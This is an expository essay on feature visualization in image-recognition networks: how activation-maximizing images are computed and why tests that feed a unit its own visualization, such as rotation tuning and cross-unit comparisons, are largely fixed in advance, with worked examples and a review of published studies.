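# Testing a neural network unit with its own feature visualization: circularity and reliability

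## Feature visualizations and the other images used to test a unit

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that makes one small part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers compute these images to find out what that part detects. If the image is covered in fur, a good first guess is that the part detects fur. Some researchers also feed the image back to the network as a test and measure how strongly the part responds, whether other parts respond too, or how the response falls off as they alter the image. But the image was created using the part's own response, which raises the question of what these tests can show about the part.

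### A unit as a function of the image

A vision network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The first array holds the image's pixels, and the last holds a score for each class in the training data, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". Each number in between is the activation of a unit. Like the scores, it is a function of the image, written $f(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $f$ is the function.

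A unit can be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, or a direction in a layer, which is a fixed weighted sum of the layer's neurons. A convolutional layer slides small filters over every position of its input. A channel is the map of one filter's responses, and averaging the map gives one number per image. The method is the same for all three kinds of unit. It depends on the weights staying frozen, so that $f$ never changes, and on anyone who has the network being able to evaluate $f$ on any array of pixels, whether or not it is a photograph.

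### Activation maximization

Activation maximization is the search for an image that makes $f$ large. It usually begins with random noise. Backpropagation, the same calculation that drives training, gives the gradient of $f$ with respect to the image: for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program moves all the pixels a little way in that direction,

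$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size, then computes a fresh gradient for the new image and moves again, until the activation levels off or the budget of steps runs out. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this to training with the roles exchanged: training changes the weights, while here the weights stay put and the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that gave the method its present form, ran 2,560 such steps for most of their images.

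One can solve the simplest case by hand, and it shows why the search needs a constraint. Suppose the unit is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, as the units of a first layer are before any nonlinearity. Then no best image exists, because doubling the contrast of $x$ doubles the activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fixed the overall size of the image, $\|x\| = \rho$, and under that rule the best image of a linear unit is $w$ itself, rescaled: a picture of the filter. The other option is to subtract a penalty for undesirable images,

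$$x^{\star} = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ measures how undesirable an image is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. With $R(x) = \|x\|^2$ the linear unit gives $x^{\star} = w / 2\lambda$, the same picture again, and a peak activation of $\|w\|^2 / 2\lambda$. Halve $\lambda$ and the "maximal" activation doubles. Even here, then, the height of the peak is partly the researcher's choice.

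Deeper units are not linear, so $f$ may have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs to whichever one is uphill from the starting noise. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts per unit on small networks and were surprised to get mostly the same pattern. With image patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12, the results no longer matched.

For an output class, $f$ can be the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores together. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. But maximizing the raw score does not keep the activations of other units low, which is a problem for measuring selectivity. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to also strongly activate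 the unit for "impala", another antelope.

### What makes the image legible

On a deep network, the plain loop produces images that people can't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of a standard classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. Such patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's classification changes. Olah and colleagues trace part of the static to layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Most of the technical work on feature visualization has gone into removing the static.

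The oldest remedy penalizes fine detail, either by making $R$ the total difference between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. This suppresses noise, but also genuine edges.

Olah and colleagues instead changed how the program stores the picture. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. The optimizer adjusts these waves rather than the pixels, with the waves rescaled so that every frequency has equal energy. They also recoded the colours to remove the correlations that colours have in photographs. These changes leave the peaks of $f$ in place but alter which direction counts as steepest, and so which peak the search reaches. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the climb or also acts as a hidden regularizer.

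They combined it with random transformations. Before each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees in either direction, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. In effect, the program maximizes the average of $f$ over many slightly moved copies, so the search favours patterns that survive small movements. This matters if a researcher later finds that the unit tolerates a 3-degree rotation of its visualization, because the search already favoured images with that tolerance.

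A separate addition, the diversity term, produces a varied set of images, because one image shows only one thing. The program optimizes several images at once and adds a penalty for similarity among them. Olah and colleagues measured similarity by comparing, between images, how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds in the same places. For one unit, a single optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, but the images all had fur in common. Dataset photographs were consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diversity term can also mislead, because penalizing similarity sometimes introduces unrelated objects, such as eyes.

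All this works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, ran the Fourier method on a vision transformer, an architecture without the sliding filters of convolutional networks, and averaged the frequency content of the results over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The visualizations had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Their remedy, MACO, separates two properties of each wave: its magnitude, or how strong it is, and its phase, or where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at the average for natural images and lets the optimizer move only the phases:

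$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x)| \text{ over natural images},$$

with $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform and $\varphi$ the phases. This halves the number of quantities to optimize, removes $\lambda$ altogether, and leaves only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. The justification comes from experiments on human vision, in which people recognize objects mainly by phase.

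Other methods search only among the images that a separate generator network can produce. The results look the most like photographs but are the hardest to interpret. Fel and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts of such an image come from the unit and which from the generator. Milder regularizers raise the same worry to a lesser degree. A visualization depends on both the unit and the settings used to produce it, so a test that uses one should report both.

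### Where the method came from and who uses it now

Searching for the images that activate a unit is an older idea than deep learning. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues extended the search from a collection of pictures to all possible pictures, named the technique, and tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They also fed the resulting images back to the network, so testing units this way is as old as the method. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to large ImageNet classifiers in 2013. In 2015 *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* produced clearer pictures with new regularizers, and *Inceptionism*, a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, did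 so with natural-image statistics. Researchers began using generator networks in 2016. A year later Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier parametrization and the random transformations, and published a visualization of every channel in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1.

The method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to inner layers of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, proposed a new variant that aligns the optimized image with the statistics of real ones. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO as one stage of a larger system: they find the neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision, compute one image that excites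 them all, pass that image back through the classifier, and translate the resulting activations into words. A 2026 version appeared among the Findings papers of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. In the same year Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, gave people visualizations of directions that sparse autoencoders had found in vision transformers. (A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations through a set of directions of which only a few are active at a time.)

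### Three kinds of test image

Channel 379 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 (3b:379) is a good running example because few units have received so much attention. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter et al., 2020) argues that it detects curves at one orientation. A researcher can test this claim by showing the unit three kinds of image.

The first is the visualization. For 3b:379, it shows a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides and, oddly, small lines sticking out at right angles, which Cammarata and colleagues call "combing". Making the visualization requires no dataset or hypothesis, but the unit's activation guides every step.

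A dataset example is a natural image chosen from a collection for the activation it produces. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 are clocks, but the photographs alone don't show whether the unit detects clocks, round rims, or curved edges in general. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. They add that the collection may lack the images needed to tell the two apart, and that looking at the nine strongest examples, as is usual, can miss whole categories of image that also activate the unit. Dataset examples do at least show how the unit responds to photographs, and they can show this at every level of activation if the researcher samples across the range instead of only from the top.

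An independent stimulus is a picture that someone draws, renders or generates from a stated hypothesis, without reference to the unit. If 3b:379 detects curves, a plain drawn arc should excite it, and the excitation should fall as the arc turns away from the orientation it detects. The experimenter can set the arc's orientation, radius and colour exactly, which isn't possible with a photograph. Cammarata and colleagues took this approach from visual neuroscience and drew hundreds of arcs. However, a drawing can test only hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

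For testing, the important difference between these pictures is how far each was chosen using the unit's own activation. The visualization was shaped entirely by that activation. The top dataset examples were also selected by it, but only from a fixed set of photographs, and the drawn arc was chosen without it. A test is circular when the quantity being measured was also used to choose the inputs, because part of the result is then settled before the test is run.

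All three kinds of picture are harder to use when a unit responds to more than one type of image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found eight types of image that excite a single "grocery store" unit. Those eight types are all related to one idea, but a polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image. Olah and colleagues found one in a later layer of the same network that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A single visualization of such a unit may show the cats but not the cars.

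### The causal claim

Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that computed images have an advantage over photographs because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". In photographs, a dog's snout appears together with eyes, ears, fur and often a lawn, so a unit that responds to photographs of dogs could be responding to any of them. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which has no such correlations, and adds only what raises the activation. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, Olah applied this reasoning to unit 4b:409. Dataset examples left open whether the unit detected dog heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The visualization showed snout, eyes and fur in their proper arrangement, and Olah took this to confirm that the unit was something close to a head detector. Cammarata and colleagues similarly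 argue that running a curve detector "in reverse" yields a curve, and that this establishes a causal link. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the 2017 claim almost word for word.

Part of the claim is true by construction. Each optimization step changes the image and tends to raise the activation, so the finished pattern does cause the activation it gets. But a pattern that causes the activation need not belong to the object a person has in mind. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for "dumbbell", the resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached. Arms merely accompany dumbbells in the world, but in that network they had apparently become evidence for the class, so the optimization produced them too.

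It is harder to show that whatever drives the unit in the synthetic picture also drives it in photographs, and regularization complicates this step. Olah and colleagues say that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces pictures with little connection to real use, while strong regularization produces realistic pictures but lets the correlations back in. The causal argument is therefore clearest for weakly regularized images, which are the hardest for people to interpret.

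Some advocates claim less for the method. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah and colleagues (2020) use visualizations as programmers use variable names, as labels that are easier to remember than numbers, and say they do not intend them to capture all of a unit's behaviour. Cammarata and colleagues ask whether such "superstimuli" represent what the unit normally does, since it might respond to something quite different at moderate activations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that networks process visualizations the way they process photographs.

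## Which results are fixed in advance when a unit is shown its own visualization

Before running such a test, it helps to state the claim in terms of $f$ and imagine a unit for which the claim is false. If that unit would give the same result, the test provides no evidence for the claim.

The simplest version of the test, which measures a unit's activation on its own visualization, only checks whether the optimizer worked. Suppose a researcher feeds the visualization of 3b:379 back to the network, gets an activation far above that of an ordinary photograph, and concludes that the unit detects curves. The result doesn't support that conclusion. A unit that detects clocks, or something no one has a word for, would also respond strongly to its own visualization, because the optimizer spent thousands of steps searching for an image that strongly activates the unit. A low activation would mean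 only that the search had failed.

The search that produced the visualization also determines in advance much of the result of rotating it or comparing it across several units, although these tests look more like real experiments.

### Rotating the visualization

The argument here is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, and it covers every unit. Suppose the search succeeded, so that no image scores higher than $x^{\star}$ on $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$. Then for any other image $y$,

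$$f(y) \le f(x^{\star}) + \lambda\,[R(y) - R(x^{\star})].$$

Now let $y$ be the visualization rotated by some angle. Rotation hardly changes a picture's overall size or the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the bracket is close to zero and the rotated copy cannot activate the unit more than the original does. The unit's orientation tuning curve therefore peaks at 0°, the orientation the visualization happened to have, unless the unit responds equally at all angles and the curve is flat.

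In practice, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one. The inequality then holds only for images close to $x^{\star}$, and a large rotation of $x^{\star}$ might activate the unit more strongly.

The derivation also applies to untrained networks. For example, consider a toy image of four pixels in a ring, where a quarter turn moves each value one place along. A linear unit in an untrained network might have the arbitrary weights $w = (2, -1, 0, 2)$. If the size of the image is fixed at $\|x\| = 3$, the image that activates the unit most is $w$ itself.

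| Turn | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, −1, 0, 2) | 9 |
| 90° | (2, 2, −1, 0) | 2 |
| 180° | (0, 2, 2, −1) | −4 |
| 270° | (−1, 0, 2, 2) | 2 |

For a linear unit, each activation in the table is the overlap between the picture and a rotated copy of it, which anyone could compute from the picture without the network. On a plot, the activations look like those of an orientation detector with a clear preferred angle, but even the way the curve falls adds no new information.

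For deeper units, how quickly the response falls as the picture is rotated depends on the network, so the width of the tuning curve is a real measurement. But it applies to only one picture, which also depends on the regularizer. A blurry picture overlaps with its rotated copy over a wider range of angles than a finely detailed one, so more smoothing will generally produce broader tuning.

The inequality also leaves open whether the activation rises with contrast. Raising an image's contrast raises a penalty on its size, so the bracket is positive and the activation may rise too. With $R(x) = \|x\|^2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the ring unit has the same visualization as before. Increasing the visualization's contrast by 10 percent raises the activation by 0.9, from 9 to 9.9, while the penalty term grows by 0.945. A contrast curve that keeps rising past the visualization is therefore not evidence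 that the search failed.

Another exception is a search that stops early, before the unit's activation reaches a local maximum. The tuning curve then need not peak at the image. Geirhos and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose the number of steps. For the six images in their opening figure, they used between 6 and 512 steps, based on what looked best.

Experiments on monkeys show how much this can matter. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, reported smooth, bell-shaped tuning around images that strongly activated visual neurons. Earlier studies of face neurons had reported ramps, in which the response keeps rising in one direction. To find out which shape visual neurons have, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used a neuron's firing rate to steer an image generator, then varied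 the final image along 10 to 20 separate directions in the generator's input space.

The shape of the tuning curves depended on how well the search had gone. After searches that had driven the firing rate high, 52% of the curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped (178 of 342) and 12% were ramps. After weak searches, 25% were bell-shaped (26 of 103) and 36% were ramps. Each curve sampled nine positions along a direction, with the optimized image at the center. The peak was at the center in 86 of the 342 curves after strong searches and in 7 of the 103 after weak ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that a neuron can show either shape, depending on where the test images lie relative to its peak. Neurons were not randomly assigned to strong and weak searches, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, but the pattern is the one expected from the inequality.

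### Tolerance that the search put there

A search that applies random rotations and changes of scale favours images that tolerate both. To see what this does to a later measurement, write $T_1, \dots, T_n$ for the random changes. The average activation that the program maximizes then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(T_i x) \;=\; f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,f(x) - f(T_i x)\,].$$

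The last term is the average drop in activation when the image moves. A tolerance test measures this same drop, which the search has already been reducing.

Suppose a unit has only two candidate images, with these activations at three angles:

| | −5° | 0° | +5° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Image B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |

Without random rotation during the search, the program returns image A, and turning A by 5° lowers the unit's activation by 80%. With random rotation, the program returns image B, and the same test lowers the activation by 14%. The unit and its weights are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the search settings.

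Averaging over random rotations doesn't move the curve's peak away from 0° either. If a pattern got its best response at 3°, turning it by 3° would centre the peak in the range of rotations and usually raise the average response, so the search tends to produce the turned pattern.

These transformations are standard. *SALVE* (2025), a method that visualizes the directions a sparse autoencoder finds, applies random transformations at every optimization step and treats them as implicit regularizers. Geirhos and colleagues got "substantially different visualizations" when they switched off the shifts, scaling and rotation that a widely used software library applies by default. Researchers who use a unit's visualization to measure its tolerance to rotation should at least repeat the optimization without rotation and report both measurements.

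### Comparing units on each other's visualizations

Another common test is to show every visualization to every unit and check whether each unit responds most to its own. If all the searches used the same constraint and found the maximum activation, this will be true of any set of units.

A second unit on the four-pixel ring has weights $(2, -2, 0, 1)$, and its best image of size 3 is again a copy of its weights. Each of the two units has an activation of 9 for its own visualization and 8 for the other's. Each responds more strongly to its own image even though the two detect nearly the same thing, so only the size of the difference is informative.

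The result of the reverse comparison, which shows one image to many units, is not fixed in advance, but it depends on each unit's scale. Doubling the second unit's weights leaves its own visualization unchanged but raises its activation for the first unit's visualization from 8 to 16. The first unit's visualization then activates the second unit more strongly than it activates the first unit, even though what each unit detects hasn't changed. A selectivity score based on this comparison therefore needs a common scale, such as each unit's range of activations over ordinary photographs.

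### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call a closely related mistake double dipping, which means using the same data to select something for analysis and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, reviewed all 134 papers using functional MRI, a type of brain scan, that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

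One of their simulations shows how the mistake works. They created an artificial brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, then added noise. Next, they selected the voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) where the response to A most clearly exceeded the response to D. Near the edge of the region, this selection included voxels where noise had raised the response to A. Although the true difference between A and B was zero, comparing them in the same data gave a significant result at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs.

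In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues generated 500 channels of pure noise with seven conditions each, which could stand for seven orientations. They matched each channel to whichever of seven ideal tuning curves fitted it best, then averaged the channels matched to the same curve. The averages showed strong and highly significant tuning, although the data contained none.

A visualization test is similar in that the researcher picks something for its response and then reports that the response is high. But the two errors have different causes. In a brain scan, selection inflates a noisy measurement, and fresh data from the same voxels would bring the figure back down. A frozen network has no noise, so feeding in $x^{\star}$ again produces the same activation, and $f(x^{\star})$ is the unit's true response to that image. The error is in using $f(x^{\star})$ to infer how the unit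 responds to other images.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, and warns that the second type can be just as hard to spot. A unit's high activation on its own visualization is an example of the second type, because the researcher already knew it from the last step of the search.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend testing on independent data unless one can show that the selection could not have affected the result. For a network, the independent data have to be different images, because repeating the measurement would be pointless.

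They also suggest running the complete analysis, including every selection step, on data known to contain no effect. The natural equivalent here is to compute the visualizations, rotate them, and draw the curves for a network with random weights. A result that also appears in the random network is not evidence of what training produced. They add that passing such a check doesn't prove that an analysis is sound. If a biased comparison must stay in a figure, they propose marking it, which would be easy for the 0° point of a tuning curve.

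Testing the images on a different system avoids this circularity. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) fitted a model that predicts human brain responses from a network's activations, then optimized images to raise the predicted response of a chosen brain region. When people viewed the images in a scanner, the targeted regions responded reliably. The optimization guaranteed a high predicted response, but it took no new brain measurements, so the regions could have failed to respond.

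### What one image can settle

A visualization proves that some image gives the unit at least the activation measured. It can also disprove a general claim about the unit by providing a single counterexample. For example, a visualization that contains no eye but produces an activation of 12 disproves the claim that the unit's activation exceeds 10 only when the image contains an eye.

| Claim about the unit | Can $x^{\star}$ settle it? | Reason |
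|---|---|---|
| Some image gives at least activation $a$ | Yes, if $f(x^{\star}) \ge a$ | $x^{\star}$ is such an image |
| Only images with a certain feature pass activation $a$ | It can refute the claim, not confirm it | One counterexample is enough, one agreeing case is not |
| No image gives more than $f(x^{\star})$ | No | The search may have stopped at a lower peak |
| The unit is selective for the pattern shown | No | This depends on its responses to images without the pattern |
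| The unit typically responds to this pattern in photographs | No | This depends on which photographs occur and what they activate |
| The unit is invariant to rotation or scale | No | The test covers one picture, and the search may have built in the tolerance |
| The unit has a single meaning | No | Other peaks may show something unrelated |

Visualizations usually give much higher activations than photographs, but $x^{\star}$ is not always the image that activates the unit most. In a network trained to resist adversarial examples, Geirhos and colleagues found units for which some photographs gave slightly higher activations than the visualization.

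The tests in the last four rows can all miss other kinds of image that activate the unit. Suppose a unit gives 10 for red vertical bars, 9 for green horizontal bars and 0 for everything else. Its visualization is a red vertical bar. Rotating that bar to horizontal drops the activation to 0, so the resulting curve suggests that the unit is sharply tuned to vertical bars. The measurements are correct, but they don't include any green horizontal bars. In a collection of photographs with more green horizontal bars than red vertical ones, the unit would respond mostly to horizontal bars.

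Unlike feeding a visualization back through the network, looking at it can give a result that was not fixed in advance. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept vectors, which are directions in a layer meant to represent concepts such as "cat" or "pool table". The researchers optimized images so that the layer's activations pointed along each vector. They saw exaggerated features of the intended concepts and took this as "suggesting a degree of alignment". They might not have seen those features, because nothing in the search required the image for "cat" to look like a cat. It would have been circular to put the images back through the network and report that the activations pointed along the vector. The visible features are fair evidence of alignment, but they leave open what else the vector responds to.

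This fits the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use visualizations for exploring and not for confirming. A visualization can suggest that a unit detects curves, but testing that idea requires images chosen independently of the unit.

### What the maximum and minimum reveal about everything else

Erhan and colleagues hoped in 2009 that the image that activates a unit most would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Geirhos and colleagues asked mathematically whether someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, can predict its activation for other images.

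The set-up is generous to the method. Images are points in $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ counts the pixel values, and activations lie between 0 and 1. The search is perfect, and it delivers the minimum as well as the maximum:

$$\Phi_{\min\max}(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of the whole function. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. Its error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation across all images.

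A decoder that ignores both pictures and predicts the halfway value, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, for every image is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that no decoder has a smaller worst-case error. For every decoder and every function $f$ in the class, some function $f'$ in the same class has the same maximum and minimum in the same places, and the decoder's prediction for $f'$ is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The second theorem shows that no decoder is guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new image's activation is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum.

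The proof uses simple functions. Let $x$ be one adjustable property of an image, such as how tightly an arc bends, running from 0 to 1. Suppose a perfect search finds that a unit's activation has a minimum of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 0.8$. One unit consistent with this result stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, then rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.8$. Another starts to rise at $x = 0.2$ and reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$. Each stays at 1 after reaching it.

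| $x$ | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit ignores moderately bent arcs, and the second responds to them as strongly as it can. Whatever one predicts for $x = 0.5$, the prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of the two. (Both functions have flat stretches, so strictly speaking 0.8 is only one of several best points. Tilting the flat parts very slightly removes the ties and leaves the disagreement almost intact.)

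Would it help to know more about the unit? Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for classes of function with more and more structure.

| What one knows about $f$ | Meaning | Can one predict $f(x)$, even roughly? | Can one tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function | No | No |
| It is a neural network | Weighted sums and simple nonlinearities | No | No |
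| It is a trained neural network | A network that minimizes the expected loss on some data | No | No |
| A limit $L$ on its steepness | The activation changes by at most $L$ times the distance between images | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is piecewise affine | Straight pieces joined together | No | No |
| It is monotonic | It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex | A straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph | No | No |
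| It is affine, with several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | The same activation for every image | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a single decoder recovers every function in the class without error. "No" means that every function in the class has a twin like the ones above, apart from a few special cases such as constant functions. The "no" is weaker for affine functions of several inputs, because a decoder can recover some of them exactly.

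Some rows allow partial predictions. For a convex function, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half. Suppose the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$ and the maximum is 1 at $x = 1$. The function could be the straight line $f(x) = x$, or it could stay at 0 until 0.5 and then rise to 1. At $x = 0.5$ these two functions equal 0.5 and 0, so a guess of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 either way.

A limit on steepness can help more. In the arc example, both units climb with a slope of about 3.3. If we knew that the slope never exceeds 2, we could rule out both units. The activation at $x = 0.5$ would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because it rises from 0 at $x = 0.2$ to 1 at $x = 0.8$ and could climb by at most 0.6 in each half of that interval.

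The affine row with several inputs differs from the case of the linear unit whose visualization is a picture of its own weights because the row limits pixel values. Suppose there are two pixels between 0 and 1, with a minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$. The unit could be $f(x) = x_1$ or $f(x) = 1 - x_2$, and for the image $(1, 1)$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The best image is in a corner of the allowed range, and many different weights lead to the same corner. Geirhos and colleagues remark that without the limit the best image is proportional to the weights, and that regularization may restore this even with the limit in place. So a suitably regularized visualization can completely describe a unit already known to be linear, but that knowledge has to come from another source, such as the architecture.

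The argument also applies to top dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks.

### Is this only a worst case?

Every unit provably has a misleading twin, but training may never produce it. Networks learn from photographs by a particular procedure, which may strongly favour units whose visualizations are reliable guides to their behaviour. The theorems' measure of error also counts a decoder as a failure if it is badly wrong about one strange image, even if it is right about nearly every photograph.

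Geirhos and colleagues accept that their analysis is a worst case, but they argue that the counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never find, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. The two arc units support this, since they differ by 0.3 on average over the whole line rather than only at an isolated point. How often training leads to such functions is unknown. Finding out would require knowing which functions training on real data tends to produce, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem.

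I think the objection is right about what the theorems prove, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem. The theorems rule out a guarantee that visualizations are reliable, but they don't show that visualizations usually mislead. Anyone who relies on a visualization is therefore making an empirical assumption about trained networks, and ought to have evidence for it.

People can use visualizations to predict better than chance which of two photographs activates a unit more. This is compatible with the theorems, because a person can be right about one unit as long as they would be wrong about some other possible unit with the same visualization. The task is also easier than the one in the theorems, because the experimenters chose one photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation. Geirhos and colleagues compare the situation to a "no free lunch"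 result, in which success on one function means failure on another. But people would fail in practice only if the other function occurs in a real network, and their success suggests that it often didn't for the units and photographs in those experiments. An observer still has no known way to tell in advance whether a given unit is one they would be right about.

The theory predicts that people should do better with visualizations of units that behave more linearly, because simple functions should be easier to infer from their maximum. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the visualizations. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs with the highest activations, ran 512 steps of optimization from each, and measured the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. A linear unit has the same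 gradient everywhere, so its angles are all zero.

Units with smaller angles at the start of the path were easier for people (Spearman's $r = -0.36$, $p = 0.001$). The relationship is modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and it weakened as Geirhos and colleagues included later steps. A second measure of linearity, the distance of the whole path from a straight line between its first and last images, showed no relationship ($r = 0.02$, $p = 0.86$). Geirhos and colleagues call the result "very preliminary evidence". The warning that Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave to neuroscientists also applies here. The significant figure comes from the part of the path where the correlation was strongest, with no reported correction for having looked at many path lengths, so it needs confirming on units that were not used to choose that part.

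## Published measurements that use visualizations as inputs

Researchers have fed optimized images back into a network to compare them with photographs, to argue that a unit has only one meaning, to measure invariance, and to identify similar units. How much the optimization predetermined the result depends on what changed between making the image and testing with it. In some studies nothing changed, while in others the researchers tested a different unit or model.

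### An optimized image against a photograph

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses. It takes features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. They froze both networks and maximized the average predicted response of one brain region at a time, treating each region as a unit. Because the model takes video as input, they repeated a single still image for 64 frames.

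One of their seven regions was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. They compared its optimized image with noise, one drawing and one photograph:

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image activated the predicted face area about four times as strongly as the photograph, so the search found an image that the model scores far above one particular portrait. The search ran for 3,000 steps from each of five random starts, and Bladon and Bent kept the start with the highest final activation. The photograph had no comparable advantage. A fairer comparison would use the best of several thousand photographs. Bladon and Bent say they included the two natural faces only to give a sense of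 scale.

The ratio of four also depends on the choice of baseline, because zero on this scale is roughly the average response. Measured from the noise images, the optimized image scores 0.359 and the photograph 0.100, a ratio of 3.6. The search settings matter too. With the same model and region, starting the search at low resolution raised the image's selectivity (the face area's response divided by the average response of the other regions) from 3.59 to 13.33.

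None of this tests the brain, because nobody viewed the images in a scanner. The voxel-weighted study described earlier took that extra step.

The appearance of the images is better evidence. The objective didn't specify eyes or noses, yet Bladon and Bent saw facial features in the results of all five starts for the face area. For MT, a motion-sensitive region, they got streaks resembling a long-exposure photograph, even though the input could not move. For a region that responds to scenes, they got parallel lines, which they declined to call scenes. However, they knew which region each image was for when they judged it. In the published grid, they also replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face that the pipeline had produced. Judgments from raters who didn't know the target region would be much stronger evidence.

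In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) inspected pictures of the units that their method kept or dropped for the class "digital watch". They write that feature visualization "confirms" that the dropped units respond to incidental things such as hands and wrists. This isn't circular either, but it has the same weakness, because it depends on the judgment of someone who knows which units the method dropped.

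### Diverse images as evidence of a single meaning

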